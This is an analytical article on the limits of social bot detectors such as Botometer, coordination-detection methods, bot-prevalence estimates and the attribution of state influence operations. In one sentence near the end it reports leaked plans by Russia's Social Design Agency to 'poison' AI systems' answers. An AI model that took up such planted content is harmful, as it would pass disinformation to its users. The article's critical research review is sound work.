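Developers usually test a bot detector on labelled accounts that they kept out of its training, and the results are often close to perfect. The detector in *FISSION* (2026), for example, correctly identified 99.6% of the bots and 98.7% of the people in a well-known dataset from 2015.

It can be surprisingly easy to get a score like this. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) reached 98% accuracy on one of the most popular datasets by checking only whether an account had tweeted the word "earthquake". The human accounts in that dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had used the word. On another dataset, checking whether Twitter had verified an account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best program. The researchers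 who assembled that dataset had started from well-known verified users and automatically labelled every verified account human.

Bot classifiers often do poorly on datasets they weren't trained on. Hays and colleagues trained classifiers on nine of ten datasets and tested them on the tenth, leaving out a different dataset each time. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of people classified correctly. Guessing would score about 0.5. In seven of the ten tests, the classifiers scored between 0.52 and 0.62. In the other three they scored between 0.77 and 0.84, but the test data in those cases shared accounts or collection methods with the training data.

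Their classifiers were fairly simple, so a more elaborate one might do better. But *Social Bots* reports much the same pattern. Classifiers made by Botometer's builders often did poorly on datasets they had not been trained on, and a few did worse than guessing.

Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) reply to these criticisms in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*. They argue that it is unfair to compare a general-purpose detector with a one-question rule fitted to a single dataset. They also argue that odd patterns in the data are unavoidable, because whoever runs a network of bots tends to make the accounts alike, and nobody can draw a random sample of all bots when many are still hidden. The second argument is a good defence of the people who collected the data, but it also means that no test can show how well a detector does on bots nobody has found.

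Performance also varies widely between known types of bot. Ferrara (2022), in *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization*, cites a test in which Botometer's second version caught 97% of one set of fake followers but less than 3% of a network known as the Bursty Bots. Later versions improved, partly by using a separate model for each type of bot, but they still have to learn each type from examples.

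More recent work hasn't solved the problem:

- The largest public dataset, TwiBot-22, has a million accounts. *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025) explains that its labels came from a mixture of hand-written rules and seven existing classifiers. A new detector that does well on it may mostly be agreeing with older detectors.
- *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) combines 15 datasets in an attempt to make detection carry over. Only one of the 15 is from after 2020.
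- *FISSION*'s detector got 20 accounts wrong in every run. Of these, 60% had fewer than 20 recorded actions, compared with 23% of all accounts in the dataset. Near-empty accounts, like those that the RT bot farm used for likes, give a classifier very little to work with.
- La Gatta et al. (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, asked language models to spot bots without any special training. One small model was right 51% of the time, and 46% when they gave it four examples. The best current models are far more capable, so this says little about what they could do.

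Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite two controlled tests of how well detectors identify accounts whose posts are written by language models. Accuracy was over 98% in one, but up to 29.6% of the accounts escaped detection in the other.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector that works equally well everywhere will mislead people if bots are rare. Suppose 10,000 accounts take part in a discussion, 5% of them are bots, and a detector correctly identifies 90% of the bots and 90% of the people.

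| | Flagged as bots | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| People | 950 | 8,550 | 9,500 |
| Total | 1,400 | 8,600 | 10,000 |

Only 450 of the 1,400 flags (32%) are correct. A researcher who simply counts flags will report that 14% of the accounts are bots, almost three times the true share.

There is a standard correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. It needs the detector's sensitivity (the share of bots it flags) and its specificity (the share of people it correctly leaves alone). The flags consist of bots that the detector caught and people it mistook for bots, so

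apparent share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

and rearranging gives

true share = (apparent share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05, the correct answer. But the result depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 86% instead of 90%, the same 14% would imply no bots, because every flagged account would be a person. If it were 95%, the true share would be about 11%, or more than a thousand bots. Researchers rarely know a detector's specificity in a new group of accounts to within a few points.

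A safer method is to check random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged accounts by hand. In the example, a careful checker would find bots in about 32% of the flagged accounts and 0.6% of the rest, which again works out to 5% of all accounts. This takes a lot of work because a sample of 200 unflagged accounts would contain only about one bot.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested the third version of the bot detector Botometer in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months, including politicians, self-declared bots and accounts that Botometer's builders had labelled. They weighted the data as if 15% of accounts were bots. With a strict cut-off of 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to people, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. Counting flagged accounts would therefore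 have given a bot share of about 5%, a third of the assumed figure, even though many of those accounts belonged to people.

Researchers often overlook this because they report the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person. That chance doesn't change when bots become rarer. Botometer's AUC in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's full data was a respectable 0.85. *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media* cites an AUC of 0.99 for Botometer's fourth version under test conditions, but even that doesn't show what share of the accounts it flags in a real discussion would be bots.

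Language and timing made detection even less reliable. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined German politicians with mostly English-language bots, only 24% of the accounts flagged as bots were bots. Scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the self-declared bots on their main list crossed the 0.76 threshold at least once, so whether such an account was flagged could depend on the day somebody checked it.

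Botometer's builders recommend comparing the whole spread of scores between two groups instead of using a cut-off. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise against this comparison too, because they found that groups made up entirely of people can have quite different spreads.

Another option is to require two detectors to agree. *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* (2026) counts an account as a bot only if Botometer and at least one other model flag it, and labels unclear cases "unknown". If two detectors like the one in the example made independent mistakes, both would flag 405 bots and 95 people, so 81% of the accounts flagged by both would be bots. But detectors trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain is probably smaller.

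### Hundreds of "bots" that turned out to be people

Gallwitz and Kreil checked what Botometer had flagged in real political research. They began with a study by Keller and Klinger, which had reported that bots rose from 7.1% to 9.9% of German parties' Twitter followers during the 2017 election campaign. When Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same cut-off, they got 51.8%. A fivefold increase in 20 months is hard to believe.

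They then took 109 accounts, every 2,500th on their list of 270,572 supposed bots, and examined each one's posts, timing, apps and conversations. They judged all 109 to be false positives. More than a fifth had tweeted only once, which was enough to give a new account a very high bot score. One of these belonged to a person who had asked Microsoft for help with an account problem in 2017.

For their second case, Gallwitz and Kreil picked 132 accounts from a list of 197,971 "bots" that Dunn and colleagues had given them. The list came from a study of vaccine tweets, which had concluded that bots played a limited role. Of the 132 accounts, 11 no longer existed and 116 showed no sign of automation. Those 116 included paediatricians, public health researchers and the World Association for Medical Law. At least two accounts were in the data because they had retweeted an appeal for a blood donor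 for a sick golden retriever, and the appeal contained the word "vaccinations".

The other five accounts did use some automation, for harmless purposes such as sharing job adverts or links about pit bulls. Gallwitz and Kreil say they found no social bots because they reserve the term for automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. Under the wider definition, which includes any partly automated account, Botometer was right about these five but wrong about the other 116 of the 121. Even if all 11 missing accounts had been bots too, 88% of the flags would have been wrong.

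Two other research teams checked their own data and also found that most flagged accounts were not bots. One looked at 500 accounts in a debate about masks and found no bots, although Botometer had flagged 29. The other checked 68 flagged accounts and found one that was automated.

Cresci and colleagues reject the broader attack on their field. Two of them, Yang and Menczer, helped to build Botometer, so they have a stake in the dispute as well as expertise. They make several objections:

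- Gallwitz and Kreil applied shifting definitions. They counted some automated news feeds as human, for example, along with people who sent tweets through other apps.
- Some of their evidence came from public figures, whose accounts are often run by staff and don't represent ordinary users. In one such test, Botometer had flagged 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter.
- They tested a single detector and then called the whole field "fundamentally flawed". Many other methods exist, including some that look for groups of accounts acting together.
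- Bot research has exposed real campaigns, and platforms have removed malicious accounts as a result.

The objection about public figures is fair, but it doesn't apply to the two main samples, which came straight from the lists of accounts that Botometer had flagged. The point about definitions matters for the few accounts with some automation, but it doesn't justify flagging the doctors and the one-time tweeters as bots. Cresci and colleagues are right that the failure of one program doesn't discredit every method. They also agree with much of the practical criticism, writing that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and advising researchers to check a sample of results by hand.

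Gallwitz and Kreil go too far in places. Their best guess for the number of bots following the German parties is zero, but finding none in a sample of 109 flagged accounts is compatible with up to about 3% of all the flagged accounts, or more than 7,000, being bots. They also didn't check the accounts that Botometer had rated human. They wrote that they had "yet to see a single credible example of a malicious social bot". The RT bot farm is one, although the authorities exposed it only two years later, through domain registrations and search warrants rather than a bot score.

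Their central criticism holds up. A count of bots that rests on a Botometer cut-off, with no hand-checked sample, isn't good evidence of how many bots there were or what they did, since most of the accounts counted may be people. Researchers still publish such work. *Unmasking Superspreaders*, from February 2026, calls Botometer a "well-validated foundation" for identifying bots.

### How many bots are there?

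*The Rise of Social Bots* (2014), an early survey by bot researchers, stated that "nobody knows exactly how many social bots populate social media". This is still true, although many percentages are cited.

The most quoted estimate is that 9–15% of Twitter accounts were bots. It comes from a 2017 study by Varol and colleagues, who ran nearly 14 million active English-language accounts through an early version of Botometer. The range reflects several versions of the model, trained on different mixtures of simple and sophisticated bots, rather than a margin of error in the usual sense.

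Ferrara, who worked on the study, reports that the classifier wrongly flagged 15% of people and missed 11% of bots in the team's labelled data. If the same error rates applied to Twitter as a whole, correcting for them would turn an apparent bot share of 15% into zero and one of 9% into a negative number, which is impossible. The error rates in the wider population must therefore have been different. Without knowing those rates, no one can tell whether the 9–15% estimate is too high or too low. Researchers were still repeating it in 2025.

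Ferrara's survey combines seven studies and concludes that about 12.5% of Twitter accounts, plus or minus two points, engage in spam. This range is much too narrow. Most of the studies looked at particular political discussions, such as the 2017 French election, and some counted posts or links instead of accounts. Ferrara co-wrote at least five of the seven, so they aren't very independent of one another. The survey also lists an accuracy of 99.4% for a study of the 2018 US midterms, which seems to be a mistake. According to the passage the survey quotes, Twitter had suspended 99.4% of the accounts that had no Botometer score.

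Twitter's own figure was lower. It said that false or spam accounts made up less than 5% of its "monetizable" users, those it could show advertising to. After agreeing to buy Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk said the true number was much higher and, as Assenmacher and colleagues recount, tried to use the disagreement to get out of the deal. Twitter's former head of security, Peiter Zatko, supported some of Musk's criticisms. The sale went through that October without a court deciding who was right.

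Both sides had a financial interest in the answer. Twitter could at least use login records and other private data, but it didn't publish enough for outsiders to check its work.

The company's figure is for false or spam accounts and the 2017 estimate is for automated ones, so the two don't necessarily conflict. An account that posts only through software is also never shown adverts, so it may not count as a monetizable user.

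Firms that sell monitoring services also publish figures for the share of "fake profiles" in particular online conversations. The term can cover bots, trolls, purchased followers and anonymous people who merely look suspicious, and outsiders usually can't inspect the method or the list of accounts. The firms also have a commercial reason to find a lot of fakes. *Where Has the Foreign Signal Gone?* (2026) cites one company's figures for bot content on X but warns that these are industry measurements and that bot detection involves substantial error.

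The same paper uses a dataset in which 43% of the accounts are labeled as bots. Researchers often collect extra bots so that a classifier has enough examples to learn from, so the share in such a dataset reflects how they put it together rather than how common bots are.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–15% (Varol and colleagues, 2017) | Accounts with bot-like scores | Active English-language Twitter accounts | Early Botometer |
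| Under 5% (Twitter, 2022) | False or spam accounts | Users who could see adverts | Unpublished internal review |
| 21.1% (2018 midterms study in Ferrara) | Accounts with bot-like scores | Accounts discussing the US midterms | Botometer |
| 66% (Pew Research Center, 2018) | Links from suspected bots | Tweeted links to popular websites | Botometer, cut-off 0.43 |
| 48.5% (*Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination*) | Accounts with bot-like scores | Users endorsing cancer misinformation | Botometer, average over many cut-offs |
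| 0.8% (*Duplicating Deceit*) | Accounts with very high bot scores | Accounts copying Indian misinformation | Botometer, cut-off 0.9 |

Pew's 66% is a share of links, not accounts, and a small number of very active accounts can post a lot of links. The 500 most active suspected bots posted 22% of the links to popular news sites, compared with 6% for the 500 most active people.

Bot shares of web traffic are an even worse guide to how many social media accounts are bots, because they count requests to websites. Suppose 1,000 people each open ten pages on a site, and one search engine's crawler opens 10,000. Bots then make up half of the traffic, although there is only one bot and it doesn't have a social media account. But a fake account that posts twice a day adds almost nothing to web traffic.

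A trustworthy estimate of the number of bots on X or any other platform would need a random sample of accounts, a published definition of a bot, and careful checks by people who can see login data. The platforms could do this and let outsiders audit the results. Independent researchers are further from being able to do it than in 2017, because X ended free data access in 2023. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers some access, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as far more limited than what came before.

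## How is coordination between accounts detected?

Bot classifiers score one account at a time, so even a perfect one would miss many information operations. The Internet Research Agency's staff posted by hand, and a paid troll who mixes posts about football with posts about immigration can look much like any other user. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) explain in *TeleTwin* that researchers turned from single accounts to groups because the more sophisticated operations mix automated and human-run accounts. An operator can make any one account look ordinary, but it is harder to hide that forty accounts keep sharing the same obscure articles.

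Group methods assume that ordinary users act more or less independently. If two apparent strangers share the same ten little-known links, they are probably connected. These methods work the same way whether software or people run the accounts, so they don't measure how likely an account is to be automated, as a bot score does.

### From shared items to clusters

Most researchers follow the same steps, which Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, describe and test on Twitter's takedown datasets:

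1. List the items each account shared, such as links or retweeted posts.
2. Give each item a weight, which is higher the fewer accounts shared it.
3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Draw a link between two accounts if their similarity is above a threshold.
5. Read off the clusters, meaning groups of accounts that the remaining links join together.

The usual measure in step 3 is cosine similarity. If each account shared each of its items once, it is

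similarity of A and B = (sum of squared weights of the items both shared) / √(sum of squared weights of A's items × sum of squared weights of B's items).

It runs from 0 for two accounts with nothing in common to 1 for two with identical lists.

Suppose account A shared items 1, 2, 3 and 4, B shared 1, 2, 3 and 5, and C shared 1, 6, 7 and 8. If every item has a weight of 1, A and B have a similarity of 0.75, and A and C have a similarity of 0.25. But suppose item 1 is the day's biggest news story and half of all accounts shared it, while only one account in a thousand shared each of the others. The standard weight is the logarithm of the inverse frequency, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 for item 1 and ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91 for the rest. The squared weights are about 0.48 and 47.7.

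| Pair | Items in common | Similarity with equal weights | Similarity with rare items weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | (0.48 + 2 × 47.7) / (0.48 + 3 × 47.7) ≈ 0.67 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 / (0.48 + 3 × 47.7) ≈ 0.003 |

The weighting barely changes the score for A and B, who share two rare items, but lowers the score for A and C, who only saw the same headline, to almost zero. Two people who each shared only one link get a perfect score of 1 even if they shared the same link by coincidence, so researchers leave out accounts with little activity. Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026), in *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, dropped every account with fewer than ten tweets.

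Networks of accounts can also be built from items other than links. Luceri and colleagues built a separate network from each of five kinds of behaviour and recorded the proportion of each operation's accounts that each network captured.

| Operation | Retweeting the same posts | Sharing the same links | Using the same sequence of hashtags | Posting similar text | Retweeting the same accounts very quickly | All five combined |
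|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 58% | 77% | 17% | 32% | 12% | 84% |
| Cuba | 94% | 44% | 82% | 73% | 71% | 97% |
| Egypt and UAE | 76% | 89% | 70% | 81% | 11% | 96% |
| Iran | 62% | 61% | 25% | 64% | 22% | 87% |
| Russia | 59% | 94% | 60% | 90% | 34% | 97% |
| Venezuela | 85% | 91% | 38% | 77% | 61% | 96% |

These networks also contain ordinary users, so the percentages aren't success rates. Still, they show that a researcher who looked only at shared links would find most of the Russian accounts but miss more than half of the Cuban ones.

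Pote and colleagues also looked at which app had sent each tweet, a detail Twitter used to record. Among 43 operations that Twitter had removed, they found five obscure apps, with names such as HelperT and T-Support, that shared a pool of 12 accounts. Activity on four of the apps rose and fell in the same hours. The accounts only retweeted, mixing posts from *Time* and the *Guardian* with posts from fake local newspapers such as "Seattle_Post" and "DetroitPost". Twelve independent users would be unlikely to behave this way, and Pote and colleagues concluded that a single operator probably ran all the accounts.

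### Time windows, thresholds and chance

Researchers have to decide how close in time two actions must be to count as coordinated. Luceri and colleagues took a ten-second window for fast retweets from earlier work, but got better results with sixty seconds. Pote and colleagues looked for accounts that posted in the same half-hour. A very short window misses staff working through a list over a shift, though it catches scripts, while a long one includes unconnected people reacting to the same event, such as a goal or an explosion. The threshold for a fast response also depends on the platform. In the 195 Telegram channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis followed through the Middle East conflicts of 2025, about one forward in ten came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

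Setting the similarity threshold involves a comparable compromise. Many researchers keep only the top 0.5% of similarity scores to avoid accusing real people. When Luceri and colleagues tried the customary settings on operations that Twitter had already identified, the AUC (here, how often an operation account outranks an ordinary one, with guessing at 0.5) averaged between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the behaviour. Choosing the best threshold for each behaviour raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.72, and for shared links and retweets the best threshold kept the top 20%. But they could find these thresholds only because they already knew which accounts belonged to the operations, and investigators don't know that in a live case.

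A strict threshold can still be the right choice if a mistake could get someone suspended. Before the 2024 US election, researchers identified 34 accounts on X in a network that used AI-made pictures of a powerful Donald Trump and a weak Joe Biden. USC Viterbi's *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* (2024) reports that the researchers deliberately used a cautious method and probably found only a small part of the activity. X had suspended eight of the 34 accounts.

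Luceri and colleagues proposed looking for accounts that are somewhat similar to many others, instead of very similar to one. They merged the five networks and ranked accounts by their centrality, which is high for an account with links to other well-connected accounts. The average AUC rose to 0.83. This approach worked less well for Pote and colleagues on a different set of 26 campaigns. Their merged networks linked at least 60% of all possible pairs of accounts, so high centrality did little to distinguish coordinated accounts from others.

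The researchers tried to remove links that could have arisen by chance. They shuffled who had shared what 1,000 times, keeping the number of items per account and the number of accounts per item the same, and counted an observed similarity only if the shuffled data rarely matched it. They also had to correct for the number of comparisons, since 10,000 accounts make almost 50 million pairs, and 2.5 million of those would pass an uncorrected 5% test by luck. They then scored each account by the largest number of behaviours that linked it to any one other account.

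The median AUC across the 26 campaigns was 0.56 without the app data and 0.64 with it, which is an improvement but still weak detection. As in bot detection, false positives do more damage when the accounts being sought are rare. The data for one small campaign, labelled "Qatar" although Twitter tied it to Saudi Arabia, contained 24 operation accounts and 12,960 ordinary ones.

Shuffling also sets a threshold that uncoordinated accounts can easily exceed. It simulates people picking items at random, with popular items more likely to be picked. Real people choose what interests them, so two keen birdwatchers who have never heard of each other will share far more of the same links than they would in the shuffled data.

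### Fans, activists and party volunteers

Accounts A and B in the worked example have a similarity of 0.67 whether they belong to two fans of the same band, two members of a climate group, two party volunteers, or one person with two fake profiles.

A band's fans may agree to post a hashtag at eight o'clock to get the band onto the trending list. They are coordinating, often very tightly, to influence the ranking software. But they are real people who use their own accounts and generally organise in the open, so it would be a mistake to call them inauthentic, even if the platform has good reason to discount their posts.

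Climate activists who paste wording from a campaign email are also real people saying something they believe. Readers may wrongly assume that each activist came up with the message independently, though readers can usually find out about the campaign. Party volunteers are harder to judge because some post under their own names with a party badge in their profile, while others pose as undecided voters on instructions from a private chat group. Both would show up in the same cluster, so a single label for the cluster would be wrong about some of its members, as it would have been for the AKP youth wing's mixed network in Turkey.

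Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* that memes and viral trends also lead people to act alike without any plan. They therefore distinguish "coordinated behavior", an exceptional similarity in what accounts do, from coordinated inauthentic behaviour. One of their datasets covers 11.3 million tweets about the 2019 British general election, in which earlier researchers had labelled accounts as coordinated if their similarity was in the top 1%. Di Marco and colleagues say the data can't establish whether those accounts were authentic.

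Showing that coordinated accounts are inauthentic requires evidence beyond similarity, such as stolen profile photographs, false biographies, or hundreds of accounts registered through one private email domain. Platforms can also check logins and devices. Similarity is a good way to decide where to look for this evidence.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, modelled only when accounts acted and whether they posted, replied or reposted, not what they wrote. The models separated state operations from ordinary Twitter users almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.96 or more. But Tian and Rizoiu note that ordinary institutions also keep regular schedules. A charity's press office, for example, could look as organised as a troll factory. Timing also didn't identify which operation an account belonged to, since a second operation kept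 the same working hours as the Internet Research Agency.

Detection errors may also affect some political groups more than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted artificial campaigns among real Telegram messages, so they knew which messages belonged to a campaign. A detector that compared the meaning of messages found the conspicuous campaigns, but its false positives were spread unevenly across political perspectives. A community whose members mostly repeat the same few sources will look more coordinated than one whose members argue with each other. A platform that applied one threshold to everyone could therefore remove more of one side's genuine supporters.

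### Did different states' operations work together?

Wang, Li and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University analysed 84,262 accounts that Twitter had attributed to state-backed operations. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023), they reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". Their two main examples were Cuba with Venezuela and Russia with Iran.

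Researchers counted every retweet, reply, mention or quote between accounts in two different states' operations. For most of the thirteen states, this cross-state activity rose and fell at different times from activity within the state's own operation, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a separate strategy. In seven of the eleven states with enough data, cross-state activity also received more likes on average than internal activity.

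The study assumed from the start that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated. It included no ordinary users for comparison, so it couldn't establish how often two busy political accounts in different countries would interact anyway. It also found few interactions between states, listing 36,139 against about 120 million tweets from the thirteen operations, or roughly three interactions for every 10,000 tweets.

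Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the analysis with a comparison group of people who had used the same hashtags at the same time. They looked at shared behaviour as well as direct interaction. For the latter they gave each account a suspiciousness score:

(its interactions with the other state's accounts / all its interactions) × (its interactions with the other state's accounts / original posts by those accounts)

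An account that sent 5 of its 20 retweets to a foreign operation with 50 posts would score 0.025. An account that sent 5 of its 5,000 retweets to an operation with 50,000 posts would score 0.0000001. The first account sought out the foreign operation, while the second probably came across one by accident.

Pantè and colleagues ran 197 tests of whether the operations scored higher than the ordinary users, and none gave a statistically significant result. The Egyptian and Emirati accounts had looked close to the "Qatar" network in the raw totals, but the p-values for that pair were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Only nine of the 197 comparisons favoured the operations at all, and neither Cuba with Venezuela nor Russia with Iran was among them.

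This removes most of the support for the 2023 claim, but it doesn't prove that the states never cooperated. If the operations and the ordinary users had behaved identically, about ten of the 197 tests should have been significant by chance. Getting none suggests the ordinary users were generally more alike across countries than the operatives were, possibly because the popular hashtags used to select them were used by people with a lot in common. A small collaboration would be hard to detect against such a group. The comparison data also covered only seven of the original thirteen states in any depth and left out nearly all of the Saudi accounts, which had started the most interactions with other states. USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025), an article about the re-examination, includes the line "These are independent efforts", which is stronger than the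 evidence allows.

The app data suggest that some states appear linked only because their accounts used the same software, which can happen without any contact between the governments. In Pote and colleagues' analysis, Russian and Venezuelan accounts fell into one cluster because both used Twibble, a commercial service that turns news feeds into tweets. Another cluster joined Russian and Iranian accounts, and its typical app was Twitter Lite, a version of Twitter's own software.

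### Five common claims, re-tested

Emilio Ferrara, who took part in the re-examination, has since tested some wider beliefs about state operations. *Five Myths About Influence Operations* (Ferrara, June 2026) analysed 25,076,853 tweets from 9,071 accounts in seven state campaigns, with matched ordinary users for five of them. Almost any difference is statistically significant in a dataset this large, so Ferrara fixed the analysis in advance, corrected for the number of tests and compared the results with shuffled data. Ferrara also included a placebo built from posts' later reception, which operators couldn't have learned from at the time.

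| Common claim | Ferrara's result |
|---|---|
| State operations are unified troll armies | They resembled small, thinly staffed desks, each keeping to its own stories |
| They succeed by using moral and emotional language | The pattern reported for ordinary users didn't appear in any campaign, and a meaningless placebo predicted engagement just as well |
| They make their own posts go viral | Their own accounts supplied only 0.10% to 5.31% of what the study calls "top-percentile reach" |
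| They learn from feedback and adapt | They mostly followed scripts, and the rare apparent responses faded back towards normal |
| They have become indistinguishable from ordinary users | Their language had drifted away from that of the 2016 trolls, but they coordinated 7 to 70 times more tightly than matched users |

Ferrara repeated the tests on twelve more groups of countries, using the same method, and again found tight coordination, drift in language and separation between desks.

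The last row of the table matters most for detection. A program trained on the vocabulary of Russian trolls in 2016 will gradually stop recognising their successors, but the accounts in an operation still have to work together. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar pattern across platforms. Models trained on the timing and actions of Twitter accounts could still identify Internet Research Agency accounts on Reddit, with AUCs of 0.90 to 0.94, while content-based detectors fell from 0.98 within one platform to 0.81 across the two.

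If an operation's own accounts supplied as little of the reach as the third row indicates, outsiders supplied the rest. Ferrara could not establish whether those outsiders were real users or coordinated accounts that Twitter had missed.

Operations can coordinate up to 70 times more tightly than ordinary users, yet the detectors described earlier do little better than guessing. This is possible because the ratio is an average over pairs of accounts, and a small operation has few pairs. Suppose that one in 10,000 pairs of ordinary users has a link, compared with 70 in 10,000 pairs within an operation. In a discussion the size of the "Qatar" one, an operation account would have on average 0.16 links to the other 23 accounts in the operation, plus about 1.3 accidental links to the 12,960 ordinary users. An ordinary user would also have about 1.3 links, so the coordination would be almost invisible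 in a single account. An operation with thousands of accounts would be much easier to see.

The sample is also narrow, despite its 25 million tweets. *Manufactured Divisiveness* (Ferrara, 2026), a companion paper on the same tweets, lists two Russian campaigns, two Iranian, two Venezuelan and one Bangladeshi, and notes that they represent roughly three independent state attributions rather than seven separate cases. Two campaigns, one Russian and one Venezuelan, account for 71% of the tweets, while the Bangladeshi one has only 11 accounts. The companion paper also counts 8,275 accounts instead of 9,071, perhaps because some of the accounts Twitter listed had no tweets in the archive. The big campaigns' tweets end in 2018, before today's language models existed. Ferrara warns that an operator who actually optimised against feedback, which such models now make feasible, would look measurably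 different.

### The operations nobody caught

Almost all research in this field relies on accounts that a platform found, removed and chose to disclose. Luceri and colleagues note that Twitter never explained exactly how it identified the accounts it removed. If it did so partly by looking for accounts that acted together, the removed accounts would inevitably be tightly coordinated. A careful operator who gave every account its own links, wording and posting times would be less likely to appear in the disclosed data. Ferrara's central finding could therefore partly reflect how Twitter searched. Repeating the analysis on more Twitter takedowns wouldn't settle this, because they would have the same bias.

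The bias also makes detectors look more effective than they are. If five of ten operations reuse the same links, and a platform catches four of those five but none of the others, the published data will contain only operations that reuse links. A method that looks for shared links could then find every account in that data and still miss half of the ten operations.

The ordinary users in these studies have problems of their own. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, assembled the comparison data for 26 campaigns that several later studies use. They searched for people who had posted an operation's hashtags on the same dates, and collected up to 100 of each person's posts from those days. They point out several weaknesses:

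- Some of the "ordinary" accounts may belong to other coordinated groups, such as cryptocurrency spammers. A detector that correctly flagged them would lose marks for it.
- The operation accounts come with their whole history, sometimes years of it, while the ordinary users have only scattered days. A detector could learn to spot this difference instead of coordination.
- The history of a hijacked account includes whatever its real owner posted before the theft.
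- Operators who avoided hashtags have no proper comparison group. In the median campaign, the ordinary users' posts contained only 31% of the operation's hashtags.

Better data are now harder to get. X no longer offers Twitter's archive and has removed the field that showed which app sent a post. Any one platform also shows only part of an operation. In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024) found that coordination before the 2024 US election frequently crossed platforms, so a network drawn from X alone would have lacked some of the links.

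Telegram publishes no takedown data. Tian and Rizoiu studied 938 public Telegram channels and found that groups of channels that forwarded the same sources also published their own posts in the same ten-minute windows more often than chance would predict. Each channel looked normal by itself. Without labels, nobody can tell whether the groups were covert networks, openly allied outlets, or newsrooms following the same events.

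## How is an operation traced to whoever runs it?

A cluster of coordinated accounts could belong to a government, a contractor, a political party or one person acting alone. Attribution is a judgement about who runs or directs an operation, and a good one includes a stated degree of confidence. It can involve four claims, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Useful evidence | Who can see it | How it can mislead |
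|---|---|---|---|
| The accounts are connected | Shared logins and devices, identical posts | Platforms see logins, anyone can see posts | Strangers may share an office or a private network, and supporters copy each other |
| The operators work from a certain country | Internet addresses, working hours, slips of language | Platforms see addresses, outsiders see the rest | Operators can disguise their location and schedule posts |
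| A named organisation runs the accounts | Domain records, payments, leaked files | Registrars, banks, courts, sometimes journalists | Names may be false, bills may go through a reseller, and files may be forged |
| A government directs the work | Contracts, orders, court filings | Investigators with legal powers, insiders, leakers | A contract may cover other work, and accusers may have political motives |

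An attribution becomes less certain with each claim it adds. Suppose an investigator is 90% sure that the operators are in China. If they are, she is 70% sure that they work for a particular company, and if they work for that company, she is 50% sure that a ministry ordered the posts. The chance that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 32%, so a headline that blamed the ministry would probably be wrong.

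### Building a case

In an essay in *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (Smith, Bateman and Jackson, 2022), Jacob Wallis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes his team's investigation of Chinese accounts that Twitter disclosed in August 2019. Many had once advertised things like Indonesian IT support or adult entertainment, then switched at the same time to posting in Chinese about the Hong Kong protests. The team suspected that somebody acting for the Chinese government had bought them from a dealer.

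The profiles claimed to be from all over the world, but their posting times matched the working day in Beijing. This is useful evidence but doesn't prove the operation was run from China, because Singapore, Manila and Perth keep the same time, and scheduling software can imitate any office hours. Twitter had better evidence because it could see that some of the accounts connected from addresses in mainland China that the country's internet filters had not blocked. Most people there can't reach Twitter, so this access suggested official permission. But some businesses also have approved connections, so it didn't prove that the government directed the accounts.

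In a later case, Wallis's colleague Albert Zhang identified a company in Xinjiang that ran YouTube channels spreading disinformation about the region to foreign audiences. Zhang then found tender documents linking the company to the regional government. Based on this evidence, the team attributed the activity to the Chinese government with high confidence.

Documentary evidence can be incomplete or misleading. Google's records of who advertised the seven pro-US news sites, for example, didn't show who chose their content. Leaked files can show what an organisation told its staff and clients. According to the Lithuanian website Res Publica, files from Russia's Social Design Agency, which works under the presidential administration, show that it planned to "poison" the answers of AI systems. But contractors exaggerate to their clients, and whoever leaks the files decides which ones to include.

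Court filings can draw on records that outside researchers can't get, as the search warrants in the RT bot farm case did. But an affidavit gives only the investigators' side, and suspects who stay in Russia are unlikely to contest it at trial.

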